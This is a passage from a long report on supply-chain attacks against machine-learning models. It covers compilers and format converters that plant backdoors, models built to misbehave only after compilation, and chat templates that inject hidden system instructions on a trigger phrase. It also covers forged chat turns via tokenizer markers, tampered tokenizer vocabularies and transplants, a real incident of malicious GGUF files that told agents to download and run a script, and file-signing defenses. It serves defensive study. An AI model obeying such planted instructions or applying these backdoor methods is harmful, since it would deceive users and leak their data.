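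The test conditions also have to match actual use. In Liu and Yan's standard tests, the quantized agents never called the attacker's chosen tool unless the prompt contained the trigger, but the trigger-free tests did not offer them that tool. The tool was always available in the demonstration described earlier, where the same files ran at 16 and 4 bits. There, the 4-bit version called it in all ten runs of an ordinary question about investment returns that did not contain the trigger. An auditor who compared the two versions without offering the tool would have missed this difference.

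## Compilers and format converters

Users know that quantization changes a model's weights, but they expect a compiler or format converter to change only how the model runs, not its answers. An attacker can tamper with such a tool so that it adds a backdoor to a clean model, or leave the tool alone and publish a model whose answers change in response to the tiny numerical differences that compiling normally causes.

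### From graph to machine code

After training, a model usually runs in a general-purpose framework such as PyTorch. A *deep-learning compiler* translates it into a program for one kind of processor, which makes it faster and may be the only way to run it on a phone. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, describe two stages:

1. The front end reads the graph and rewrites it in the compiler's own notation. It then makes changes that help on any processor, such as merging neighboring operations so that the processor fetches data from memory less often.
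2. The back end adapts each operation to the target processor. It divides the work among the processor's cores and generates machine code.

The developer can also choose the numeric type, such as 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. A *format converter* only writes the model to a new file that another program can read. One common target is ONNX, which Childress and colleagues describe as a hardware-neutral standard for recording a model's operations, shapes and data types.

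Chen and colleagues show what merging does to a tiny model with two operations. The compiler works out the constants in advance and shortens the formula:

((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1*x* + 0.2

The two formulas are algebraically equal, but a computer rounds after every operation, so doing fewer operations, or the same ones in a different order, can change the last digits of the answer.

A compiler that splits a long sum between two cores changes the order of addition, which can change the result because computers round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but still round. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3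 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

Chen and colleagues measured how compilation changes the scores of three ordinary image classifiers. They used three popular compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on a standard processor and a graphics processor, and tested each combination on 100 images. The compiled model's scores always differed from the original's, with the largest differences between about a trillionth and a millionth. The predicted label never changed.

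### A compiler that adds a backdoor

The idea of a malicious compiler is much older than deep learning. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a compiler with a rule that recognized the Unix login program and translated it incorrectly, so that it also accepted a password known to Thompson. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this rule, so Thompson added a second one. When the compiler translated its own source code, the second rule inserted both rules into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and every later version of the compiler would still contain them.

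Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect anyone who runs it through untrusted tools. The same argument applies to any program that handles other programs, and he expected tampering to be harder to find the closer it is to the hardware.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applied compiler backdoors to machine learning. The attack uses a modified version of the TVM compiler that adds a small branch to each model's graph during compilation. The branch checks the input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The attack doesn't change the training data, the weights or the original graph.

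An attacker could get such a compiler into use in several ways. Users might download a model that someone else has compiled, as they do when an app includes one. They might install a compiler, or use an online compilation service, without checking how it was built. The attacker might also contribute code to an open-source compiler, such as support for a new processor.

The backdoor worked every time on both images and text, did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and had almost no effect on running time. Random testing would be very unlikely to find the trigger. Clifford and colleagues found no match for their text trigger in all of Wikipedia. A determined defender who knew the general style of the trigger could search the roughly 4.8 million possibilities for text, but the 2³⁰⁰ possibilities for images are too many to search.

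Inspecting the compiled program is possible but difficult. In one language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and the whole decompiled program was several times that length. The added functions had revealing names, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove those names. Even a readable graph is hard to check. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. They also report that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in ONNX and TensorFlow files on Hugging Face, although no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

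Clifford and colleagues considered several defenses and found none that reliably stops the attack:

- Running the model a second time with slight noise added to the input could destroy the trigger and expose the backdoor through the difference in answers. This doubles either the running time or the hardware, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.
- Auditing the compiler's source code could work if the attacker had submitted source code. But the added code contains no ordinary bug for an automatic tool to report, so someone would have to read it line by line.
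- Compiling each layer separately would keep the compiler from seeing the model's input and output together. An attacker could get around this by passing the trigger along from layer to layer.

Clifford and colleagues advise against using a different compiler for each layer. Doing so would force the attacker to compromise more tools to carry the trigger through the whole model, but every extra compiler is another possible target, and tampering with the first layer alone can do serious damage. For safety-critical uses, they recommend rejecting precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. They also want compiler teams to review contributions more strictly, even if that means supporting fewer processors and losing some efficiency.

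### A converter that ran code from the files it converted

An attacker can control a conversion tool without writing or distributing it. In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described how a model file could take over a public conversion service meant to make models safer.

Many PyTorch models use a file format that can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, that holds only the weights and some descriptive data. To help people switch, it ran a service that converted PyTorch files and sent the result to the model's owner as a *pull request*, a proposed change that the owner can accept. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model.

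The service had to load the old file to convert it, and loading it ran any code inside. HiddenLayer, a security company, confirmed this on the live service with a file that made it contact an outside address. An attacker could have used the same access to steal the official conversion bot's credentials and propose altered models to any project on the site. On a separate system built to resemble the service, the researchers also showed that malicious code could stay active between users and alter later conversions.

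The converter's one safeguard rejected any new file more than 1% larger than the old one. The malicious file could disable this check because the file's code ran in the same program. Comparing the two versions is unreliable if the attacker controls the program that compares them.

At the time, the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One of the Google models had more than 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model and did not take the bot's credentials. It told Hugging Face about the weakness before publishing.

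The script that Hugging Face has since published for the service loads PyTorch files in a restricted mode that accepts only weights. It then reloads the converted file, compares every table of weights with the original, and stops if any number differs. This blocks the attack that HiddenLayer described, but the script alone does not show that the rest of the service is secure.

This conversion should leave every number unchanged, so an exact comparison is possible. A full match proves that the converted weights are the ones the owner uploaded, but not that they are harmless.

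Other converters have had similar flaws. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors library, lists a PyTorch conversion utility as vulnerable to code execution. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) reports that a malicious file could run code through another Hugging Face conversion tool. Zero Day Initiative published the warning without a fix after a bug bounty program rejected the report as out of scope, and its only advice was to restrict use of the product.

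### A model built around an honest compiler

Chen and colleagues asked whether an attack could succeed without a compromised tool. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a model with a backdoor that appears only in the compiled version. The victim tests the model, finds nothing wrong, and compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler.

A difference of a millionth can matter because many neural networks have steps that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose such a step switches on above 0.6 and its input is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the numbers in one order gives exactly 0.6 and leaves the step off, while another order gives slightly more and switches it on. Later layers can then magnify the difference until it changes the answer.

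The researchers attacked six image classifiers using the same three compilers and two types of processor as before. The table shows each model's range across the six combinations of compiler and processor. "Agreement" is the share of clean test images that received the same label before and after compilation.

| Model | Classes | Attack success before compiling | Attack success after compiling | Lowest agreement |
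|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 10 | 10.39–10.80% | 100% | 99.98% |
| VGG16 | 10 | 9.74–9.98% | 100% | 99.97% |
| ResNet18 | 100 | 1.26–1.45% | 99.99–100% | 99.96% |
| VGG19 | 100 | 0.97–1.05% | 99.94–99.98% | 99.92% |
| ResNet34 | 200 | 0.59–1.86% | 99.88–100% | 99.91% |
| ResNeXt29 | 200 | 0.60–1.07% | 96.64–100% | 99.92% |

Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance would. Afterwards it almost always worked, although the 100% in the paper's abstract is slightly too high for some models. Agreement on clean images was also close to the 99.94% to 100% found for untampered models. Four backdoor detectors scored the uncompiled models similarly to clean ones, while a conventional backdoor stood out in their scores.

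The attack lowered VGG16's accuracy on clean images from 93.04% to between 90.09% and 92.76%. A reviewer with a clean version for comparison might notice a loss of three points, but one who saw only the published model would have no reason to be suspicious.

The attack also worked with the TensorRT and MLIR compilers and on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. These models classified programs and Yelp reviews, and the trigger worked 99% of the time after compilation. Chen and colleagues did not test large models that generate text, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on a chatbot.

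Whether the backdoor appears can depend on the compiler and processor. One experiment used a ConvNet designed to misbehave only with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor. The attack succeeded 99.79% of the time with that combination and about 10.8% of the time, close to chance, with the other five. A reviewer who compiled this model for a standard processor would not find the backdoor, even if they knew the trigger.

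Changing compilers is still an unreliable defense, as is changing quantizers. Attacks prepared for one combination often worked in others, and one version of VGG19 reached 100% in all of them.

### Changed predictions in public models

Compiling can also change an ordinary model's answer without an attacker. Chen and colleagues took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler for a graphics processor. For each model, they searched for images on which the two highest-scoring labels were almost tied, so that a tiny numerical difference could reverse their order. They then replaced the less important pixels in each image they found with random values, and continued as long as the remaining pixels still changed the prediction at least 80% of the time.

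The researchers found such patterns, which they call natural triggers, in 31 of the 100 models. This shows that a popular model and its compiled version can disagree repeatedly on related inputs, but it is much weaker evidence of danger than the attack on the six classifiers. The patterns covered large parts of the image and in one case could replace 25,373 pixels. Searching for them required access to the model's internals. The prediction also moved only between two labels that the model already scored almost equally, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the label.

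### Testing accuracy and numerical tolerance

A developer who checked a compiled model by measuring its accuracy on a standard set of test images would miss both a compromised compiler and a crafted model, because the images do not contain the trigger. ImpNet left accuracy unchanged. One of the attacked ConvNets scored 87.65% both before and after compilation.

A stricter test gives both versions the same inputs and compares their scores. If *M*(*x*) is the original model's list of scores for input *x* and *C*(*x*) is the compiled model's, the test sets a tolerance ε and requires

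|*C*(*x*) − *M*(*x*)| ≤ ε

for every score on every test input. This is a good way to find ordinary faults, such as a missing layer or a table of weights in the wrong place, which usually cause differences much larger than a millionth.

The test can also guarantee that the label stays the same on a particular input. If no score moves by more than the tolerance ε, the highest score can fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε cannot disappear. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a lead of 0.2 is safe, but a lead of 0.000001 could disappear. The natural triggers all involve leads too small for this guarantee, which is why Chen and colleagues object to the large tolerances in earlier compiler tests.

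This guarantee covers only the inputs in the test. Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards that a compiler might meet:

- *Semantic equivalence*: both versions give identical scores on every possible input.
- *Decision equivalence*: both versions give the same label on every possible input.
- *Observable decision equivalence*: both versions give the same label on every input in a finite test.

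The compilers in their study met only the last of these, and no finite test can establish either of the others.

A smaller tolerance would not help against the crafted models. On clean images, the step that activates the backdoor stays off in both versions, so their scores differ by no more than usual. On an image with the trigger, the scores differ enough to change the label, but the reviewer does not know the trigger. Paired audits have the same weakness. A tolerance of zero would reject every compiled model that Chen and colleagues measured, including all the clean ones.

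An ImpNet-style compiler would also pass *metamorphic testing*, which changes a model in ways that should not affect its answers and checks that the compiled versions agree. The compiled versions would agree on every clean input, with or without the backdoor.

### Reducing the deviations or their effect

Chen and colleagues tried *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training, on three of the attacked models. It reduced attack success from 100% to 24.43% on ConvNet, from 100% to 18.39% on VGG16, and from 99.99% to 4.78% on ResNet18. These rates were still well above the clean models' 9.95%, 9.95% and 1.10%. After fine-tuning, a search of 1,000 inputs still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers per model. Fine-tuning also requires labeled data and considerable computing power, and it produces a new model that needs its own review.

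Higher precision should make the attack harder because it makes rounding errors smaller. In tests on ConvNet, the attack succeeded less often with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit or 16-bit ones. But 64-bit weights take twice as much memory as 32-bit ones, and most people compile a model to make it more efficient. Keeping every operation in its original order would eliminate this source of deviation, but it would also prevent many of the changes that make compiled models fast.

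Formal verification would prove mathematically that a compiler preserves a model's behavior. An existing method for MLIR can check a limited set of the compiler's changes, but only for logical errors. Floating-point deviations occur even when the compiler's logic is correct, so Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot be applied directly to their attack. A useful proof would have to bound the deviations and account for their effect on the rest of the network.

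### Checking one compiler with another

Thompson's attack has a known countermeasure. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a method that Wheeler published in 2005 and extended in a 2009 dissertation with a formal proof. *Diverse double-compiling* tests whether a compiler's executable program really corresponds to its source code. In the simplest case, where a compiler was built from its own source code by an earlier copy of itself, it works as follows:

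1. Take a second, independent compiler and use it to translate the suspect compiler's source code.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the final program with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

The program from step 1 usually has different bytes from the suspect executable, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But if neither compiler has been tampered with, the program behaves as the source code specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly the same output as the suspect executable. If the suspect executable contains Thompson's hidden rules, the final programs will differ, because nothing would cause the second compiler to add those rules.

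The method requires the suspect compiler to be deterministic when it translates its own source. The second compiler doesn't have to be completely trustworthy, as long as it doesn't contain hidden rules that affect this test. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC and a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

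A match proves only that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source code. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft Visual Studio that quietly added data-reporting calls to users' programs. The test will pass if the code that adds such calls is in the compiler's source.

Someone could hide a backdoor in the executable of a machine-learning compiler while publishing clean source code. To help detect this, a defender could build the compiler with two independent sets of tools, compile the same model with both builds, and compare the results. The compiler would need to always produce the same output from the same model, which could be difficult when it chooses the fastest code by timing alternatives on the user's hardware. Clifford and colleagues do not assess this method as a defense against ImpNet, and Chen and colleagues do not assess it against their own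 attack.

Compiling a model with two different machine-learning compilers is a weaker check. The compilers will normally produce different machine code, so the defender can compare only the compiled models' answers, which again requires a tolerance and a set of test inputs. Diverse double-compiling would also not flag an honest compiler that activates the backdoor in one of Chen and colleagues' models, because that compiler does what its source code specifies.

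## Chat templates, tokenizers and other file contents a reviewer may miss

Quantizing, compiling and converting a model change its weights, its graph or how they are stored. But a model artifact also contains a chat template and a tokenizer, which determine what the model receives and how its answer appears to the user. An attacker who alters either one can change what the model does for its users without changing any of the developer's published weights.

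### From the screen to the model

Suppose a user types "Is tea hot?" into a chat program. The table shows what a made-up template and a tokenizer with a tiny vocabulary do to this message.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The user types a message | Is tea hot? |
| The template marks who is speaking | A marker that opens the user's turn, the message, a marker that ends the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
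| The tokenizer splits the text | Opening marker / Is / tea / hot / ? / end marker / assistant marker |
| The tokenizer looks up each piece | 1, 40, 51, 62, 7, 2, 3 |

The model receives only the seven numbers, and its output is also numbers. If it outputs 88, the tokenizer looks up that entry and the user sees "Yes".

The markers have reserved numbers, and the model learns in training that 1 means the start of a user's message. Many templates also add a *system message*, which contains standing instructions that the model gives priority over the user's. Chat windows normally show neither the markers nor the system message.

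In the notation used for images, *x* is the message on the screen, *T* is the template and tokenizer together, and *T*(*x*) is the list of numbers. An image-scaling attacker prepares *x* and relies on an unmodified *T*. Here the attacker can also supply *T*, because the template and tokenizer come with the model.

### Why a chat template is a program

Chat templates need loops and conditions because conversations vary in length and some include a system message, images or tool results. Most developers write their templates in Jinja2, a general-purpose templating language. The software that runs the model executes the template before every reply. A condition can depend on what the user typed, so a template can behave normally until a certain phrase appears.

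A GGUF file begins with a header and a metadata table, which holds the chat template and the tokenizer's vocabulary. A list of the weight tensors comes next, followed by the weights. A Safetensors release usually has the template in a separate text file that anyone can open. To see the template in a GGUF file of several gigabytes, a user needs a special tool or a page on the hub.

A chat template can be dangerous by running code on the user's computer or by changing the model's input. In 2024, the researcher Patrick Peng disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) examined GGUF models for this problem. Developers can prevent it with a sandbox, which limits what a template can do to the computer. But a sandboxed template can still add a sentence to the model's input, because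 templates normally add text.

### A clean template on the page, another in the download

A repository on Hugging Face often offers one model as several GGUF files of different sizes, each with its own copy of the template. Fogel's July 2025 report for Pillar Security, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, revealed that the hub's page showed only the first file's template. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the popular 4-bit version, so a user who checked the page before downloading the 4-bit version would see only the clean template. The search page in LM Studio, an app for running models locally, didn't show templates at all.

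This mismatch needs no rounding or resizing. The reviewed and deployed versions differ simply because they are two different files.

Pillar told Hugging Face and LM Studio before publishing. Hugging Face replied that this concerned how its page displays templates and was not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

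It is unclear whether Hugging Face has changed the display since then. Neither company had committed to a fix, according to a 2026 study by Pillar and Fujitsu described below. OWASP (2026), a software-security organization, scheduled a talk by two of the same researchers for November 6, and the talk's abstract still lists the hub's metadata viewer among the things that falsely reassure users. This suggests that the problem remains, but the abstract does not specify whether the viewer still shows only the first file's template.

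### What an altered template can do

The 2025 report demonstrated the attack on one model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested it on eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. They altered each model's template so that a trigger phrase in the user's message would add a hidden instruction to the system context. One instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, and another was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They ran every model with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger.

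| Measure, averaged over models | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Answers with a visible planted address | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with a planted address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with an encoded planted address | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, so a reader who didn't know the subject would have little reason to doubt them. The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 80% for planted addresses, which is true of the first two kinds but not the encoded one.

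These figures mostly measure how readily the models follow instructions, since the hidden instruction told them to answer wrongly and most did. The researchers found that models that follow instructions more faithfully were also easier to attack, but they do not claim to have shown that one causes the other.

Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so a paired audit that used only ordinary prompts would find no difference.

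Three of the eighteen models ran on four popular inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed by less than 5% on average between engines. This is expected, since each engine executes the template before the model receives any input.

Fogel and colleagues also tested AI agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for measuring prompt injection. The agents achieved the attacker's goal in 60.9% of triggered cases with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the cases where the attack on Qwen failed, the model either thought only about the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, and the researchers do not attribute its low rate to caution.

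Defenses against prompt injection usually mark or filter text from outside, such as a web page or an email. On the AgentDojo benchmark, one such defense had no measurable effect because the planted instruction arrived in the system message. On a second benchmark, a defense reduced Mistral's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent could no longer complete any ordinary task. In a separate demonstration, a web-browsing agent with an altered template bought two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, it also sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server, and the purchase went through as usual.

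### What scans and surveys have found

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The hub's scanners flagged none of them, although the published evidence is a screenshot for a single model. The scanners look for known malware, unsafe code in model files and flaws in binary programs, and a template with a hidden instruction contains none of these.

Several people have since searched public models for altered templates. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, describes a survey in which the software company Splunk examined 156,838 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. The templates are near the start of each file, so Splunk could download about 20 MB per file instead of several gigabytes. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had roughly 50 templates worth inspecting and found none malicious. Some files contained a different template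 from the one in the repository's metadata, but the differences were in style or in support for other software.

*Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 models by an unnamed author, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty try to run code on the user's computer, and four alter the model's behavior. This is weaker evidence than the Splunk survey. The audit claims no false positives but also describes its findings as prompts for review rather than verdicts. The one behavioral example it names comes from a repository with "test" in its title, so it could be somebody's experiment.

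### Five malicious repositories in November 2026

Later that year, a search found templates being used in real attacks. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26 for the security project Malspark. Five of them, from two accounts, contained malicious GGUF files. By the next day, the five repositories' download counts totaled 2,428.

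Two of the repositories contained a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer. The attacker had placed it after the weights, in a part of the file that model-running software never reads, so the models loaded and answered normally. An altered template made the models begin their replies with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the program. The other three repositories had no such program, but their templates added a false system instruction that told AI agents to download and run a script.

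Most of the attack therefore depended on a user or a model following instructions. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), loading one of the first two models was not enough to start the spying program. The agent attack needed a model that followed the instruction and an agent with permission to run commands. The word "victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is also too strong. The report itself explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody has published a count of infected computers.

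The account behind the first two models uploaded them on November 22 and 24 with clean templates, then replaced the templates on November 26. A reviewer who read the templates before then would have approved them. Anyone who downloaded either file before the change still has the spying program, but not the request to start it, which came with the new template.

By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen found an exact copy of one of the files still available in Ollama's library, where the page showed 173 downloads. Copies on users' own computers also remain.

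The attackers tampered with the files' contents rather than exploiting weight rounding, so these models would have been just as dangerous at full precision. Compression mattered only because GGUF is the usual format for quantized models and many people download such files from strangers.

The incident also shows a weakness in virus scanning. Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, writes that the hub scans only files under 2 GB. Even the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-4B from the first section is larger than that. A scanner and a loader may also read the same file differently, so a clean scan may not cover everything that matters.

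### Text that looks the same to a person

Some attacks leave the model's files, including the tokenizer, unaltered and rely on deceptive text instead, much as an image-scaling attack relies on a deceptive image.

Many tokenizers begin with *normalization*, which converts different forms of the same text into one. For example, a computer can store "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Normalization makes the two identical, and some versions also turn the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones. The tokenizer then splits the text, usually giving a common word its own number and a rare word several.

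If someone inserts an invisible character after the "h" in "hot", the message looks the same on the screen. But unless normalization removes the character, the toy tokenizer can no longer find the entry for "hot", so the model receives separate numbers for "h", the invisible character and "ot" instead of 62. Replacing the "a" in "tea" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter has a similar effect.

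In *Bad Characters* (2021), Nicholas Boucher and colleagues attacked language systems with invisible characters, look-alike letters, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. A single change could noticeably worsen a vulnerable system's output, and three were enough to make most of these systems useless. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

Many different strings look identical on screen, so a reviewer can miss differences that are present in the exact string the model receives. In image scaling, by contrast, detail is lost before the image reaches the model. Deleting all invisible characters would prevent some of these attacks but would also damage legitimate text, since Persian spelling and many emoji rely on these characters.

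A tokenizer may also convert text that a user typed into the reserved number for a marker that separates turns. Open models publish the text of these markers, so a user can look it up. In the toy example, a message that contained the text of the end marker would produce a 2 in the middle, as if the user's turn had ended there. The rest of the message could then pass for a new turn from someone else.

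Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested 256 tokenizers from popular chat models and found this problem in all of them. Developers can switch on a setting meant to prevent it, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable even then. The setting covers only tokens the publisher has labeled "special", and many publishers leave the label off the markers for tool calls and reasoning. Someone who controls a web page or document that an agent reads can exploit the problem without changing the model.

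The researchers fix this by processing messages with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce reserved numbers. The template inserts those numbers directly. This closes the route completely, but its effect on attacks was uneven. The table shows how often five models obeyed an instruction planted in the text. The last row covers only the two models whose templates support tool results.

| How the planted instruction appeared | Ordinary tokenizer | Modified tokenizer |
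|---|---|---|
| As plain text | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| After an imitation of a marker | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| As a forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| As a forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| As a forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Removing the real marker often made little difference because the models followed text that resembled a marker nearly as often. For forged system messages, removing it made the attack more successful. The modified tokenizer helped more when the system message included a sentence instructing the model to treat the user's text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that sentence reduced the success rate of plain-text instructions to 4.1%, but forged user turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time. The modified tokenizer lowered their success rate to 50.0%.

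### Altered tokenizer files

An attacker who can publish a model can also edit its tokenizer. NVIDIA points out that a tokenizer is a plain-text file and much easier to modify than weights. The weights still rely on the old vocabulary, so any change to the vocabulary list creates a mismatch between the text the user reads and what the model processed. If someone changed entry 88 in the toy vocabulary from "Yes" to "No", the model would still produce 88 for "Yes", but the user would see "No".

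In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report for HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated this with models that use tools. Changing one vocabulary entry was enough to redirect web addresses through another server, replace a harmless command with a destructive one, or add a second tool call whenever the model made one. The method works with Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF. Further training does not rebuild the vocabulary, so models derived from an altered model inherit the change.

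The report gives demonstrations without success rates. An altered entry affects every answer that uses it, so it should be easier to notice in testing than a rare trigger. But the test has to use the tokenizer that came with the model and examine the final text. An auditor who supplied a clean tokenizer, or compared only the numbers from two versions, would find no difference.

A less obvious attack leaves every existing entry alone and adds a new one. Developers sometimes combine models with different vocabularies, which requires a *tokenizer transplant*. Each token has a row of numbers that represents it inside the model, and the receiving model has no rows for the other model's extra tokens. Common transplant software describes each extra token as a mixture of tokens that both models share,

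new row in donor ≈ β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + …

and then applies the same mixture to the receiving model's rows,

new row in receiver = β₁*b*₁ + β₂*b*₂ + …

where *d* and *b* are the shared tokens' rows in the two models. For example, let the mixture be the first shared token minus the second. If their rows in the donor are (1.0, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5), the result is (0.1, 0), which is close to nothing. If their rows in the receiver are (1.0, 0.5) and (−0.8, 0.3), the same mixture gives (1.8, 0.2), which can make the token far more prominent.

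Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, used this difference to design tokens that rarely appear in the donor's output but appear often after a transplant. They tested all 20 pairings of five small models. In ten of these, the token appeared in at least half of the receiving model's answers on one set of prompts and in at most 5% of the donor's answers on any set. With another donor, Gemma-2-2B, they targeted 13 receiving models, each with its own added token. For eight of them, the token appeared on average in over 99% of the receiving model's answers, and in at most 3% of the donor's.

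This attack closely resembles a quantization-conditioned backdoor, except that a developer acting in good faith activates it by transplanting tokens instead of rounding weights. The attacker must know in advance which model will receive the tokens. Further training of the combined model suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the training data. Testing or quarantining new tokens before deployment is more promising, because the developer knows which ones the transplant added.

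### Why these files are easier to check

Unlike a model's weights, a chat template is short enough to read. A person who reads it can find a condition that depends on the user's words without having to guess the trigger phrase.

A reviewer can also compare the template with the original publisher's. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) recommends doing this before using any model. The tool extracts the template from the GGUF file and lists every line that differs from the official version. Unlike the weights, the template doesn't need to change during conversion, so each added line needs an explanation.

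A tokenizer vocabulary like Qwen3.5-4B's is too long to read, but a program can compare every entry with the official list and report even a single change. This comparison would not help if the original were malicious, such as the donor in a transplant attack.

The comparison has to use the file that will run, since the hub's page may describe a different one. The templates in the November attack changed days after the upload, so the comparison also has to be repeated after every update unless the user keeps the approved file. Signing, covered in the next section, can show whether a file has changed since it was approved.

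Fogel and colleagues note that companies often edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, so a hub that flagged every edited template would raise too many false alarms. They suggest that hubs instead look for the typical structure of a backdoor, in which a condition on the user's words adds a system instruction. Such a scanner would have caught both of the altered files they checked, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the structure.

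A hub could also have people read the templates. In April 2026, the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, because most uploaders copy an existing one. Once a reviewer has approved a template, a program can recognize exact copies of it, so people only have to read new or altered versions.

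## Signing files, repeating conversions and testing what is run

A signature helps someone who downloads a quantized model check who published the file. Repeating the conversion helps them check whether the file really comes from the model it is named after, and testing the file helps them learn how it behaves.

### What a signature proves

Signing begins with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Capitalizing the first letter of the text "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with matching hashes can be treated as identical.

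The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. It works like this:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the release, including the tokenizer and configuration, and lists the results in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a *private key*, a secret number that only the publisher holds.
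3. The publisher distributes the manifest and signature as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. It then checks the signature with the matching *public key*, which can verify signatures but cannot create them.

If an attacker changes one character of the tokenizer, the tokenizer's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest, the manifest no longer matches its signature.

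Publishers can also sign without guarding a key for years by using Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that identity, and a public log records the signing. The user has to specify whose signature to expect, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

That last step matters because an impostor can sign an altered model with their own identity, and the signature will be valid. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the signing project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, says that several accounts on Hugging Face have offered Llama models, including one belonging to Meta, the real developer, and others belonging to security researchers who wanted to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it.

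A publisher can also sign a new version of a file. The people behind the malicious GGUF files of November 2026 controlled their own accounts, so they could have signed both the clean templates and the altered ones that replaced them. A reviewer who had kept the approved file's hash would still have noticed the change.

The signature also has to cover the whole release. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and edit templates and metadata afterwards. Signing every file and checking the signature when the model runs would block the attack in that study, but this is rare on open hubs.

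Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures are needed even when a hub is secure, because the hub's protections don't cover files outside its control. A signature can travel with the files when companies copy them to internal mirrors, other sites re-host them, or some users carry them by hand to computers with no network connection.

### Who signs models, and who checks

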